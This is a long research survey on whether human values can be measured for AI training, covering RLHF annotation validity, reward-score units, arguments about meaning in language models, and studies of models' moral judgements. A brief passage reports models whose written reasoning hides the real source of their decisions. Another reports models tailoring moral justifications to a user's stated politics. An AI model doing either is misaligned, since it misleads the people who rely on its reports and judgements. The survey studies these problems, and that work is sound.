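Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) answer Michell in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accept his criticism of the many psychologists who just add up people's answers and call the total a measurement. But modern psychometricians use item response theory, which treats a hidden attribute as the explanation for a pattern of answers and predicts what the pattern should be. Psychometricians often reject these models because the data don't fit. Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that testing a model's fit can't isolate the assumption that the attribute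 is a quantity, since each model also assumes, for instance, that the answers depend on a single attribute. They reply that no science tests its hypotheses one at a time.

They also argue that a real attribute could fail Michell's test. If very able people overthink an easy question, ability and easiness will not simply add together, but the question may still provide information about ability.

In his reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell says that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. He adds that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts, so a researcher who responds to every failed model by changing some other assumption never tests the assumption that the attribute is quantitative. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that we can test a model as a whole, but that helps only if researchers sometimes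 blame that assumption when a model fails. *What are we really measuring* describes Michell's critique as "largely ignored rather than refuted".

### Two readings of "helpful"

Some AI researchers have adopted construct validity as a practical tool. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use it to explain a failure in American healthcare. Several programs meant to find the patients who most needed extra care used the predicted cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients one program selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have corrected the error, because the programs would still have been predicting cost instead of need.

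In RLHF, annotators can choose different answers because they interpret the word "helpful" differently. Suppose a user has just failed a driving test. Answer A explains how to book another test and what examiners look for, while answer B reassures the user that many good drivers fail at first. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative chooses A, and one who takes it to mean supportive chooses B.

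If both annotators make the same choices a month later, their judgements are reliable. Whether they are valid depends on what the developer wanted to know. If the developer meant "informative", only the first annotator's choices are valid. The question also lacks measurement invariance, which means it does not measure the same thing in different people.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) associates poor reliability with random errors and poor validity with systematic ones. Averaging removes only the random errors. If fifty annotators read "helpful" in a way that favours response A and another fifty read it in a way that favours response B, their choices will split evenly. The reward model will then give A and B equal scores, as it would if all hundred annotators were indifferent.

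Since repeating the question would not reveal the problem, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking people how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. They add that a developer might tailor the model to each user if annotators want different things, but should fix the question if annotators understand it differently.

This distinction is useful but less clear for evaluative words. The second annotator may read "helpful" as supportive because she thinks someone who has just failed a test needs comfort more than advice. The developer could ask separately which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. If the annotators agree on both, they disagree only about which matters more for being helpful. Changing the instructions to "informative" would make the annotators' choices consistent, but would also settle the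 disagreement in the first annotator's favour.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should be open about how they define what they measure. It distinguishes a background concept, which covers everything people understand by a word, from a systematised concept, which is one explicit definition. Developers should settle on a definition before they write annotation guidelines and collect measurements. In practice, they often go straight from the broad concept to the guidelines. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests for stereotypes, had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

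Writing a definition down also lets people without technical training object to it. In one of Wallach and colleagues' examples, disabled people might notice that a definition of demeaning text doesn't cover calling them "inspirational".

### What one point of reward means

The Bradley–Terry formula determines what a gap between two reward scores means. If P is the probability that annotators choose answer A over answer B, we can rearrange the formula as:

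P/(1 − P) = exp(r_A − r_B)

r_A − r_B = log(P/(1 − P))

The left side of the first line is the odds of choosing A, so the gap between the scores is the logarithm of those odds. A one-point gap means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a two-point gap means about 7.4 to 1. This unit has a clear public meaning, so it partly meets Uher's requirement that others can interpret the result, but it describes how often people choose an answer, not how much value the answer has.

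Unlike an object's weight, the gap also depends on who the annotators are and how they work. Random errors shrink it even though the answers stay the same, as happened when Wu reversed some of the labels.

The zero point of a reward score is arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Suppose an answer about tax scores 6 and a poem scores 3. When annotators have only compared answers to the same prompt, adding 10 to every poem's score would fit their choices equally well. Percentage changes in scores are meaningless for the same reason. A rise from 2 to 3 is 50%, but if we add 100 to both scores, it becomes about 1%.

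A score can also be large when little is at stake, because it reflects how lopsided the annotators' choices are. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, which adds about 4.6 points. Only 60% prefer an answer that warns of a dangerous drug interaction, because most of them don't know that the warning is correct. The warning adds about 0.4 points, so the spelling correction counts for more than eleven times as much.

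We can apply a version of Michell's test to these scores. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, both gaps are one point. The gap between A and C should then be two points, so annotators should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, no set of scores fits exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle, such as A to B, B to C and back to A. To check this, developers would need many judgements of the same pairs, which the usual datasets don't provide.

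Passing the test would show that annotators' choices have an additive structure, but not what the scores represent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habit such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats can fit the formula perfectly. The reward model then includes the habit in its scores, and a strong enough habit can make the worse answer score higher. In a Bradley–Terry model, the advantage that longer answers had in the PRISM-X experiment would add about 0.45 points to the score per 100 characters.

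By Uher's standard, a score that partly reflects length is not a measurement of quality, because researchers can't attribute it to quality alone. Borsboom's definition requires only that quality exists and that differences in quality cause differences in the scores, so the scores could measure quality even if length also affects them.

A developer who calls the score a measure of value is therefore making several claims that the formula does not contain:

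1. Each answer has some amount of value.
2. Differences in that value cause the annotators' choices.
3. Equal gaps in log-odds correspond to equal gaps in value.
4. The result applies to people other than these annotators.

The claim about causes is plausible when one answer is clearly better, such as a correct sum compared with a wrong one. The claim about equal gaps is much harder to defend, as the spelling mistake shows. Mina's inability to rank freedom against security is a reason to doubt that all values come in amounts on a single scale. Whether the result applies to other people depends on whom the developer recruited, but researchers can check this.

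### Can a measure be objective if it depends on values?

Even with a perfect instrument, a developer would still have to choose which meaning of "helpful" to use. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a "mixed claim" if it is empirical but defines at least one of its terms using a value judgement. For example, to test whether long commutes reduce well-being, researchers need a view of what makes a life go well. "This model is more helpful than that one" is also a mixed claim. Alexandrova accepts such claims in research, but wants researchers to state their value judgements openly and let the people affected challenge them.

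Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, make a similar case using the philosopher Heather Douglas's work on objectivity. Douglas distinguishes eight senses of the word. One is value-neutral objectivity, in which a person takes a balanced position across a range of values. Another is interactive objectivity, in which a result comes from open discussion among people with different outlooks. People can have values and still be objective in either of these senses.

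InstructGPT shows how much these choices matter. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and in a voluntary survey 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI initially told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so a "better" answer meant different things at different stages of the project. The judgements were still not arbitrary, because OpenAI could say what it had asked for each time and others could disagree with it.

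Barman and colleagues recommend recruiting more diverse annotators. This would expose developers to more points of view, but it would not by itself produce interactive objectivity, because annotators work alone without discussion and a standard reward model's scores follow the majority where they disagree. A more promising suggestion is to have a diverse panel debate and write the instructions. Barman and colleagues would exclude racist and sexist values from those instructions, using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point. They acknowledge that people interpret the Declaration differently, so the panel would still have to make contested judgements.

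Such a panel could make the meaning of "helpful" clearer and fairer, but it would not answer Michell's objection, because people can agree on a definition of helpfulness even if helpfulness is not a quantity.

### When a price is good enough

Like a price, a reward score can be useful without measuring value. Wallach and colleagues argue that measurements need stronger evidence when more is at stake, and that developers have to recheck a measurement's validity in each new context. The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on how they plan to use the score.

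| Use of the score | Is a pragmatic quantification enough? |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt | Usually, if new annotators similar to the intended users agree with the choices |
| Deciding whether an answer is safe enough to show | Not without calibration, because the zero point can differ between prompts |
| Reporting that the average reward rose by 20% | No, because the percentage depends on an arbitrary zero |
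| Adding a harmlessness score to a helpfulness score | Only if the developer can defend the exchange rate between them |
| Claiming that a model has better values | No, because this requires evidence about value as well as choices |

Comparing the scores of answers to the same prompt is the use closest to what annotators did, and any constant added to all of those scores cancels out. For uses such as safety checks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration step that turns scores into probabilities. A developer could do this by checking how often answers with a given score turned out to be unsafe.

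A point of harmlessness and a point of helpfulness both represent odds of 2.7 to 1, but on different questions, so adding the two scores is risky. In the total, near-unanimous agreement that one answer is more polite could outweigh a narrow majority's concern that it is dangerous. The developer has to decide how much harm a given amount of help can justify, because the log-odds don't determine this.

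Much of this is a limit of current methods, since developers could define their concepts, test whether log-odds add up and check what else affects the scores. Measurement can also improve greatly, as it did for temperature. Early instruments could only show that one thing was hotter than another, but physicists later developed a scale with meaningful units. They could do this because temperature has a quantitative structure. If some values differ in kind, as Michell suspects many psychological attributes do, no improvement in method will let an instrument express them as amounts of one thing.

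## Can text carry the values that choices leave out?

People can write about what they value without expressing it as an amount. The canteen's till record fits thrift and moral conviction equally well, but a message from the office worker telling a colleague "visiting an abattoir put me off meat" would be strong evidence of conviction. Text also preserves arguments. When two people dispute whether a manager was cruel or merely strict, each has to cite facts that support their word, such as whether she meant to humiliate anyone. Such arguments show how people apply thick concepts to particular cases, which clicks and scores out of 100 cannot.

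Language models learn from an enormous amount of this writing, so they might pick up values that choices leave out. The most radical objection is that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any of the words mean.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and what people intend to communicate:

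M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, so each member of M pairs an expression with an intent that a person could use it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

Their best-known argument is a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so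 it cannot help.

The argument assumes that meaning connects language to something outside it, that a model trained on text receives only form, and that form does not contain enough information to recover the connection. If all three assumptions are right, no amount of text would be enough.

Bender and Koller make the same point about computer code. A model that has read millions of Java programs without seeing any run cannot learn what they do. They concede that some code includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, which would give a suitably equipped learner a weak form of grounding, a connection between symbols and what they stand for. Stories may do something similar for evaluative words. A novel that describes in detail what a man did to his brother, then has a neighbour call it cruel, works rather like a test case for "cruel". Bender and Koller could reply that the description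 is also only words.

The story's prediction about performance has not held up well. In 2019 Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 what to do about a bear, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice. As with Dreyfus's argument about relevance, the claim about what machines understand has held up better than the claim about what they can do. Bender and Koller also exempt from their argument systems that learn from more than form, for example from photographs. Developers now train many models on images and on tasks with checkable answers, so the argument applies more clearly to a model's initial training on text than to the finished product.

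### Which premise is false?

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends conceptual role theory, the view that a word's meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to each other, not from the things the word refers to. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to it. If a country made its postage stamps from glass or tracked them entirely online, we would still recognise them as stamps, because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner may be able to infer those concepts from the text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement.

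This reply is a stronger objection to Bender and Koller's story than to their definition of meaning. They allow that people can intend to communicate about bank accounts or imaginary worlds, so "justice" is not a counterexample to the definition. But the reply is persuasive for evaluative words. Much of what we know about "cruel" is how it relates to suffering, intention and blame, and people spell out those relations when they argue about cruelty.

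Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, challenge the premise that models receive only form. In their example, ants crawling through sand trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants' pattern is meaningless, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano, since Gödel proved the theorem. Even if Luke has read nothing else about Peano, his word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself. A language model also learns from sentences with this kind of history, so its words may refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that they do, because it is unclear whether a model belongs to the community of speakers.

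If they are right, though, reference is too easy to be much use to a developer. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms. Similarly, a model's word "cruel" might refer to cruelty even if the model could not recognise a cruel act. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related objection, that the history of words explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses but gives an incomplete description.

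According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick doubts that a thought experiment can settle the question and would have researchers examine whether a model's internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. Results so far are mixed. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, found that people's concepts had much the same structure across cultures, languages and methods of testing, while the models' concepts lacked this consistency. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), which tested newer models, found that predicting text was enough to produce human-like representations of concepts.

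### Who writes, and what they leave out

Vromen (2024) argues in *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* that language models model writing rather than minds. If so, a model that understood every word might still misjudge what people value, because some people write far more than others and everyone leaves things out.

English is heavily over-represented in the text that developers use. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews the effects. In one set of tests, models completing Arabic sentences too often chose Western foods, drinks and personal names, and even models built only for Arabic did this. Another study compared ten models with survey data on values from twenty countries. The models matched the United States best, ahead of even their developers' own countries. This is a limit of current data, since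 people in other countries also write or could be interviewed, but translating English text into Arabic would not remove it.

Writers also omit what everybody knows. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, which are common but rarely described in print, because people usually mention a dog's legs only if it has lost one. Decent behaviour may be under-reported for the same reason, since people rarely write to a friend that they waited their turn in a lunch queue.

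There is good evidence that models can fill many of these gaps. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) tested models on everyday American norms, most of them unwritten. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in people's average judgements, and GPT-5's for 91%. Both predicted the consensus more accurately than almost every individual. Unstated norms probably leave written traces when somebody breaks them, as when a customer complains about a man who pushed in. A small community that writes little would leave fewer of these traces. The models' errors were also systematic, so asking the same model again would not remove them.

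A harder problem is that people write for an audience. Company websites praise integrity, and obituaries rarely mention that the person was stingy. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models described their own ethics in terms of abstract, universal principles, and suggested this may reflect the kinds of moral argument prominent in their training text. People who publish moral arguments often appeal to principles, but someone who visits a difficult uncle every Sunday out of loyalty may never write about it.

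More public writing of the same kind would not close this gap. Diaries and private messages might, but people have good reasons to keep those from developers. Choices can help here, because the person who visits their uncle gives up every Sunday afternoon to do it, which suggests that the visits matter to them. Text and choices have different weaknesses, so each can be used to check the other.

### Can models tell a good deed from a good sentence?

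Researchers have been testing models' moral vocabulary for several years. In 2021, a system called Delphi attracted attention by answering moral questions with short verdicts such as "It's rude". More recent studies examine the basis for such verdicts.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models keep different kinds of "good" apart. The researchers wrote 17 sentences describing acts that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but many open-weight models mixed up morality and grammar.

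| Model | Its morality ratings and people's morality ratings | Its grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Its grammar ratings and people's morality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The models' moral judgements were very close to people's, but morality also affected their judgements of grammar. Qwen2.5 7B scored the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. Closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, did not show this effect, and Cho and colleagues reduced it by altering the activity associated with morality inside the models. The effect therefore looks like a limit of current methods, not of text itself.

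Some closed models did mix morality with economic value. Cho and colleagues added an irrelevant object to sentences, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and compared the models' ratings of economic value with the object's price. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings correlated at 0.60 with price and 0.46 with morality. This result is harder to interpret because nobody asked people to rate the same sentences for economic value, and people might also have let morality affect their ratings.

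In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested whether 14 small models have separate mechanisms for morality. They used 227 pairs of phrases that differed in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, manners, beauty or the quality of evidence. Five people checked the categories. The researchers then studied individual attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. They copied each head's output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

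In every model, the ten heads the researchers had identified as most important for moral verdicts also contributed to the other kinds of verdict. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for the others (a ratio of 1.00), and without the word the ratio was 0.90. The models could still tell the standards apart, and after five examples they named the standard that people had assigned to a pair 81–92% of the time.

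This shared machinery might help explain why morality affects ratings of grammar. Both studies included Qwen2.5 7B, but neither tested the connection. The shared machinery also doesn't show that the models' grasp of morality is shallow, since psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement. There is still reason for caution, because Liga and colleagues found that many internal features that seemed to detect morality mostly responded to the word "morally", whatever the phrase was about.

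### Predicting judgements in other cultures

Models match moral judgements less well outside the United States. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions on moral dilemmas with the values of native speakers of each language, who had judged the dilemmas independently. The two rarely matched, and they matched in different ways in different languages. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral scores with answers to two large international surveys and found that no model did well across all countries.

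The language of a prompt can change how a model reasons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the instructions did not mention ethics. In one desperate scenario, Anthropic's Opus model used *dōgi*, a Japanese word for moral duty, in 37% of its Japanese runs and the word "moral" in 3% of its English runs. The researchers chose their list of moral words after inspecting the answers, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that writing in different languages carries different moral vocabularies.

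Language models may learn vocabulary from text more easily than experience. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested whether models reflect what it is like to live with corrupt or trustworthy institutions. It gave models 24 short scenarios in nine languages. The right thing to do should depend on how well local institutions work in 15 of the scenarios but not in the other nine. The models' ratings varied about as much across languages in both groups. Perhaps this experience rarely gets into writing, or later training removed the differences.

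Varying the language of a prompt may also be a poor way to test for it, since a prompt in Spanish doesn't indicate whether its writer lives in Madrid or Lima. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) avoids this problem by naming two countries and asking whether their people judge a topic similarly. It used models as old as GPT-2, so its results reveal little about current ones, but the design would be worth repeating.

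### Knowing what people value without valuing it

Someone can use evaluative words well and predict people's judgements without caring about what the words name. A successful con artist, for example, knows what "trust" means and can predict what will make a pensioner feel safe. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). It cites a warning by Haas and colleagues that a model might imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

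*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which people rated a model's moral advice as comparable to or better than a professional ethicist's. But *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes research in which models adjusted their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. A model that can argue like both a conservative and a liberal has learned a lot about both from text, but this flexibility makes it hard to infer from any one answer which views the model would express consistently.

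Better tests could narrow this gap. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests give models scenarios with the moral features already highlighted, then check only the verdict. If a question mentions that a lie will hurt a friend, the model doesn't have to notice this itself. They propose testing whether models can find the relevant features themselves, weigh them, and recognise when they need more information. This would separate judgement from mimicry better than checking only the verdict does, though a very good mimic could still pass.

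*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models do not have it. This matters less for a model that only helps infer human values than for one that acts on its own for days at a time. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale.

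### What a value label licenses

Some researchers use models to label the values in people's conversations without addressing what the models understand. In the largest such study, *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) collected 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement and had a version of Claude list the values each side expressed. It found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies and 2,483 in users' messages. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

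The labels were defined differently for Claude and for users. Claude's labels covered values that its choices implied, an approach that Huang and colleagues trace to Samuelson's revealed preference, so they are subject to the difficulties of inferring values from choices. To protect privacy, users' labels covered only explicit statements, so they depend on what people say. The method found no human values in 54.9% of the conversations, although those users presumably valued something.

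The most common human value was authenticity, which appeared in 3.8% of conversations. It appeared most often when people were creating marketing material, writing fiction or working on job applications. Someone who asks for a cover letter that sounds authentic has said what they want from the letter, but may care little about authenticity otherwise, so the label is much better evidence of what people want from a task than of what they value in general.

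| Conclusion from the label "authenticity" | Does the label support it? |
|---|---|
| The user's messages expressed a concern for authenticity | Yes, according to the reviewers' checks |
| The user wanted this piece of writing to seem authentic | Often, depending on the task |
| The user treats authenticity as important in life | Not without evidence from other situations |
| People value authenticity more than justice | No, because the ranking depends on what they use Claude for |

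The 98.8% supports only the conclusion about what the messages expressed. It comes from checking the labels Claude produced, so it would not reveal values Claude missed. The results also depend on how the researchers worded the question. Claude found user values in 45.1% of conversations when told to list them, but in 64.3% when separately told to classify how Claude had responded to users' values. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is "impossible to fully determine underlying values from conversational data alone". Asking a sample of users whether they recognised their labels would help, as would checking whether the same values appeared when those users did something else.

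Labelling the values in a comparison can also fail to show why annotators preferred one answer to the other. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) labelled 6,501 items from a public Anthropic dataset used for RLHF. The five labellers agreed well after discussing a shared list of values, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. "Information seeking" was the most common value, at 37%, and justice and rights were the least common, at 3%. But the study combined the answers that annotators had chosen with the ones they had rejected, so its percentages describe what the conversations were about. A value that was equally common in both sets of answers would not help explain the annotators' preferences.

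## Can human reasoning be recovered from choices, explanations and written text?

A developer who wants to know why annotators preferred one answer to another can look for evidence of their reasoning in their choices, the explanations they give when asked, and the arguments people publish. Of these, choices are compatible with the widest range of possible reasoning.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke calls "quus", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

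| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 and 41 | 97 | 97 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Asking for 68 + 57 would reveal this rule, which gives 5, but not a rule that differs from addition only when the numbers reach a million. Nobody will ever work through every sum, so some rule other than addition will always fit the answers a person has given. Even an answer of 5 might come from someone who was adding and made a mistake, since, as Winch said, a person can follow a rule and still get it wrong.

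Kripke goes further and argues that nothing in the person's past behaviour or mind makes it true that they meant plus, because any instruction they gave themselves, such as "count both piles together", is open to equally odd readings. Many philosophers reject that conclusion, but the weaker claim about what an observer can infer from a finite list of answers is much harder to dispute.

This ambiguity rarely causes trouble in arithmetic. Quus needs an extra clause, so Occam's razor favours plus, but it doesn't help this way with unidentifiable goals. Real pupils do follow deviant rules, though. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described children who subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. These children get 58 − 23 right but answer 25 to 52 − 37. A teacher who set only problems like the first would credit them with a method they had not learned. One well-chosen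 problem reveals the mistake, so the limit here is in the data collected so far.

Two people can also apply the same rule by different procedures. Asked for 24 × 36, one person adds 24 × 30 to 24 × 6, which is 720 + 144. Another notices that both numbers are six away from 30 and works out 30² − 6², which is 900 − 36. Both get 864, and they would agree on every other multiplication too, but their speeds would differ. The second person should find 59 × 61 (3,600 − 1) quicker than 59 × 64, while the first should find them about equally hard.

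In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models. A model may solve the same problem as people while using different representations or search strategies. Timing can help detect such differences, but only with what they call a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which property of the model corresponds to which human measure. For example, some researchers treat a model's uncertainty about the next word as a stand-in for human response time. A model that matches people under one assumption may not match them under another.

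### Asking people how they decided

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't correctly explain how they reached an answer or a choice. In their best-known experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

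Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring plausible causes, much as an outsider would. Wu's participants, who defended answers they had rejected, seem to have done something similar.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experiment's position effect appears only when one compares many shoppers, which no individual shopper could do. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced them. If they examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse, they would tend to end up on the right without considering position. Neither objection makes the reasons the shoppers gave correct, however, since the pairs were identical and none could have been better made than another.

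K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought the reliability of verbal reports depended on what researchers asked and when. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and a later book, they argued that people can accurately report whatever they are currently attending to. Someone who mutters "nine hundred, take away thirty-six" while multiplying reveals a procedure that can't be seen from the answer alone. Reports are much less reliable if the researcher waits, or asks people to explain themselves, because explaining requires fresh thought. By these standards, Nisbett and Wilson's method was flawed because they asked for explanations after the fact. Highly practised steps, such as recognising a face, may leave nothing to report.

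In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies and found that thinking aloud slowed people down but did not reliably change how well they did. Asking people for explanations did change their performance. Puzzles that require sudden insight may be an exception. In 1993 Jonathan Schooler and colleagues found that people solved fewer of them when thinking aloud, though later studies have not always found this. Even an accurate report can leave out most of what happened. In practice, a recording of an annotator talking while comparing two answers is better evidence than a paragraph written afterwards to justify the choice.

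### Verdict first, reasons later

People's explanations of their moral judgements may be an especially poor guide to how they reached them. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually judge by quick intuition and then look for reasons to defend the judgement. He drew on interviews about a fictional brother and sister, both adults, who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemned them and cited dangers that the story had excluded. When the interviewer pointed this out, many dropped those reasons but still said the pair had done wrong.

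Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people do not believe the story's assurance that nobody would be harmed. If so, harm is their reason, and a sensible one. Joseph Paxton and colleagues had already shown in 2012 that arguments can change people's judgements of this case. Participants who had two minutes to think became more accepting of the siblings after reading a strong defence than after a weak one. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom added that an intuition may come from earlier reasoning. Someone who reasoned their way into vegetarianism ten years ago may now recoil from a steak before thinking about it.

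Haidt's theory suggests that moral writing is often a poor record of how its author reached a verdict. The writing can still be evidence, since Haidt allowed that other people's arguments can change our intuitions. A reason that someone finds afterwards can also affect their later judgments. People who defend a verdict by appealing to fairness can be held to fairness next time, and may go along with it. For a developer who wants to know what people will stand by, the reasons they give afterwards can matter more than what first moved them.

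### What a finished proof leaves out

The steps in a published argument are rarely the ones its author took, even though such arguments look like the best record of reasoning available. In a 1963 radio talk, the biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper was a fraud. He meant that a paper's orderly form misrepresents the guesswork that led to it, not that scientists invent results. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that one of his main ideas about a new class of functions came to him as he stepped onto a bus, while he was not thinking about mathematics. A proof leaves out how such ideas arrived and any weeks its author spent on approaches that failed.

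People never write down some of the knowledge they use. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and said that we can know more than we can tell. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one.

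A proof records why a theorem is true, which is usually what its readers want. A model trained on proofs can therefore learn a lot about which steps are valid, but it gets little evidence of how mathematicians decide what to try next or when to give up. Notebooks, drafts and recorded conversations would supply some of this evidence, which suggests that much of the gap is due to limits in current data. Text of any kind is less promising for learning skills that people have but cannot describe.

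Similar caution applies to the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Shah and colleagues cite research in which the written steps omitted the real source of a decision or justified an answer the model had in effect already reached.

### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to capture human thinking from behaviour with a language model called Centaur. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They rewrote each session as plain text, including the instructions and each choice, and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on the transcripts, scoring it only on how well it predicted the participants' responses. They left the original network unchanged and trained added parameters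 amounting to 0.15% of its size.

On participants whose data had been held back, Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models, each built for one type of task. The penalty is the same negative logarithm that developers use to train reward models. A model would get 0.44 by always giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. The equivalent probability is about 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, so the gain was consistent, though not enormous.

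Binz and colleagues also tried tasks that Centaur had not trained on.

| New task | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt on magic carpets | The story, which had been about spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing among three options with unknown payoffs | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

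The three-option task was a fairly easy test, since Psych-101 already contained similar tasks with two options and with more than three. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that this is why anyone judging such a model must look closely at its training data. The logic questions came from an American law school admission test. If the experiment kept that test's usual five options, giving each an equal probability would produce a penalty of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's. Centaur's result would then be an improvement on Llama's but little evidence that it captures how people reason about logic.

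Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) later provided stronger evidence in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They built a collection of experiments about 3.5 times as large and found that Centaur's extra training consistently improved its predictions on tasks that were not in its training data.

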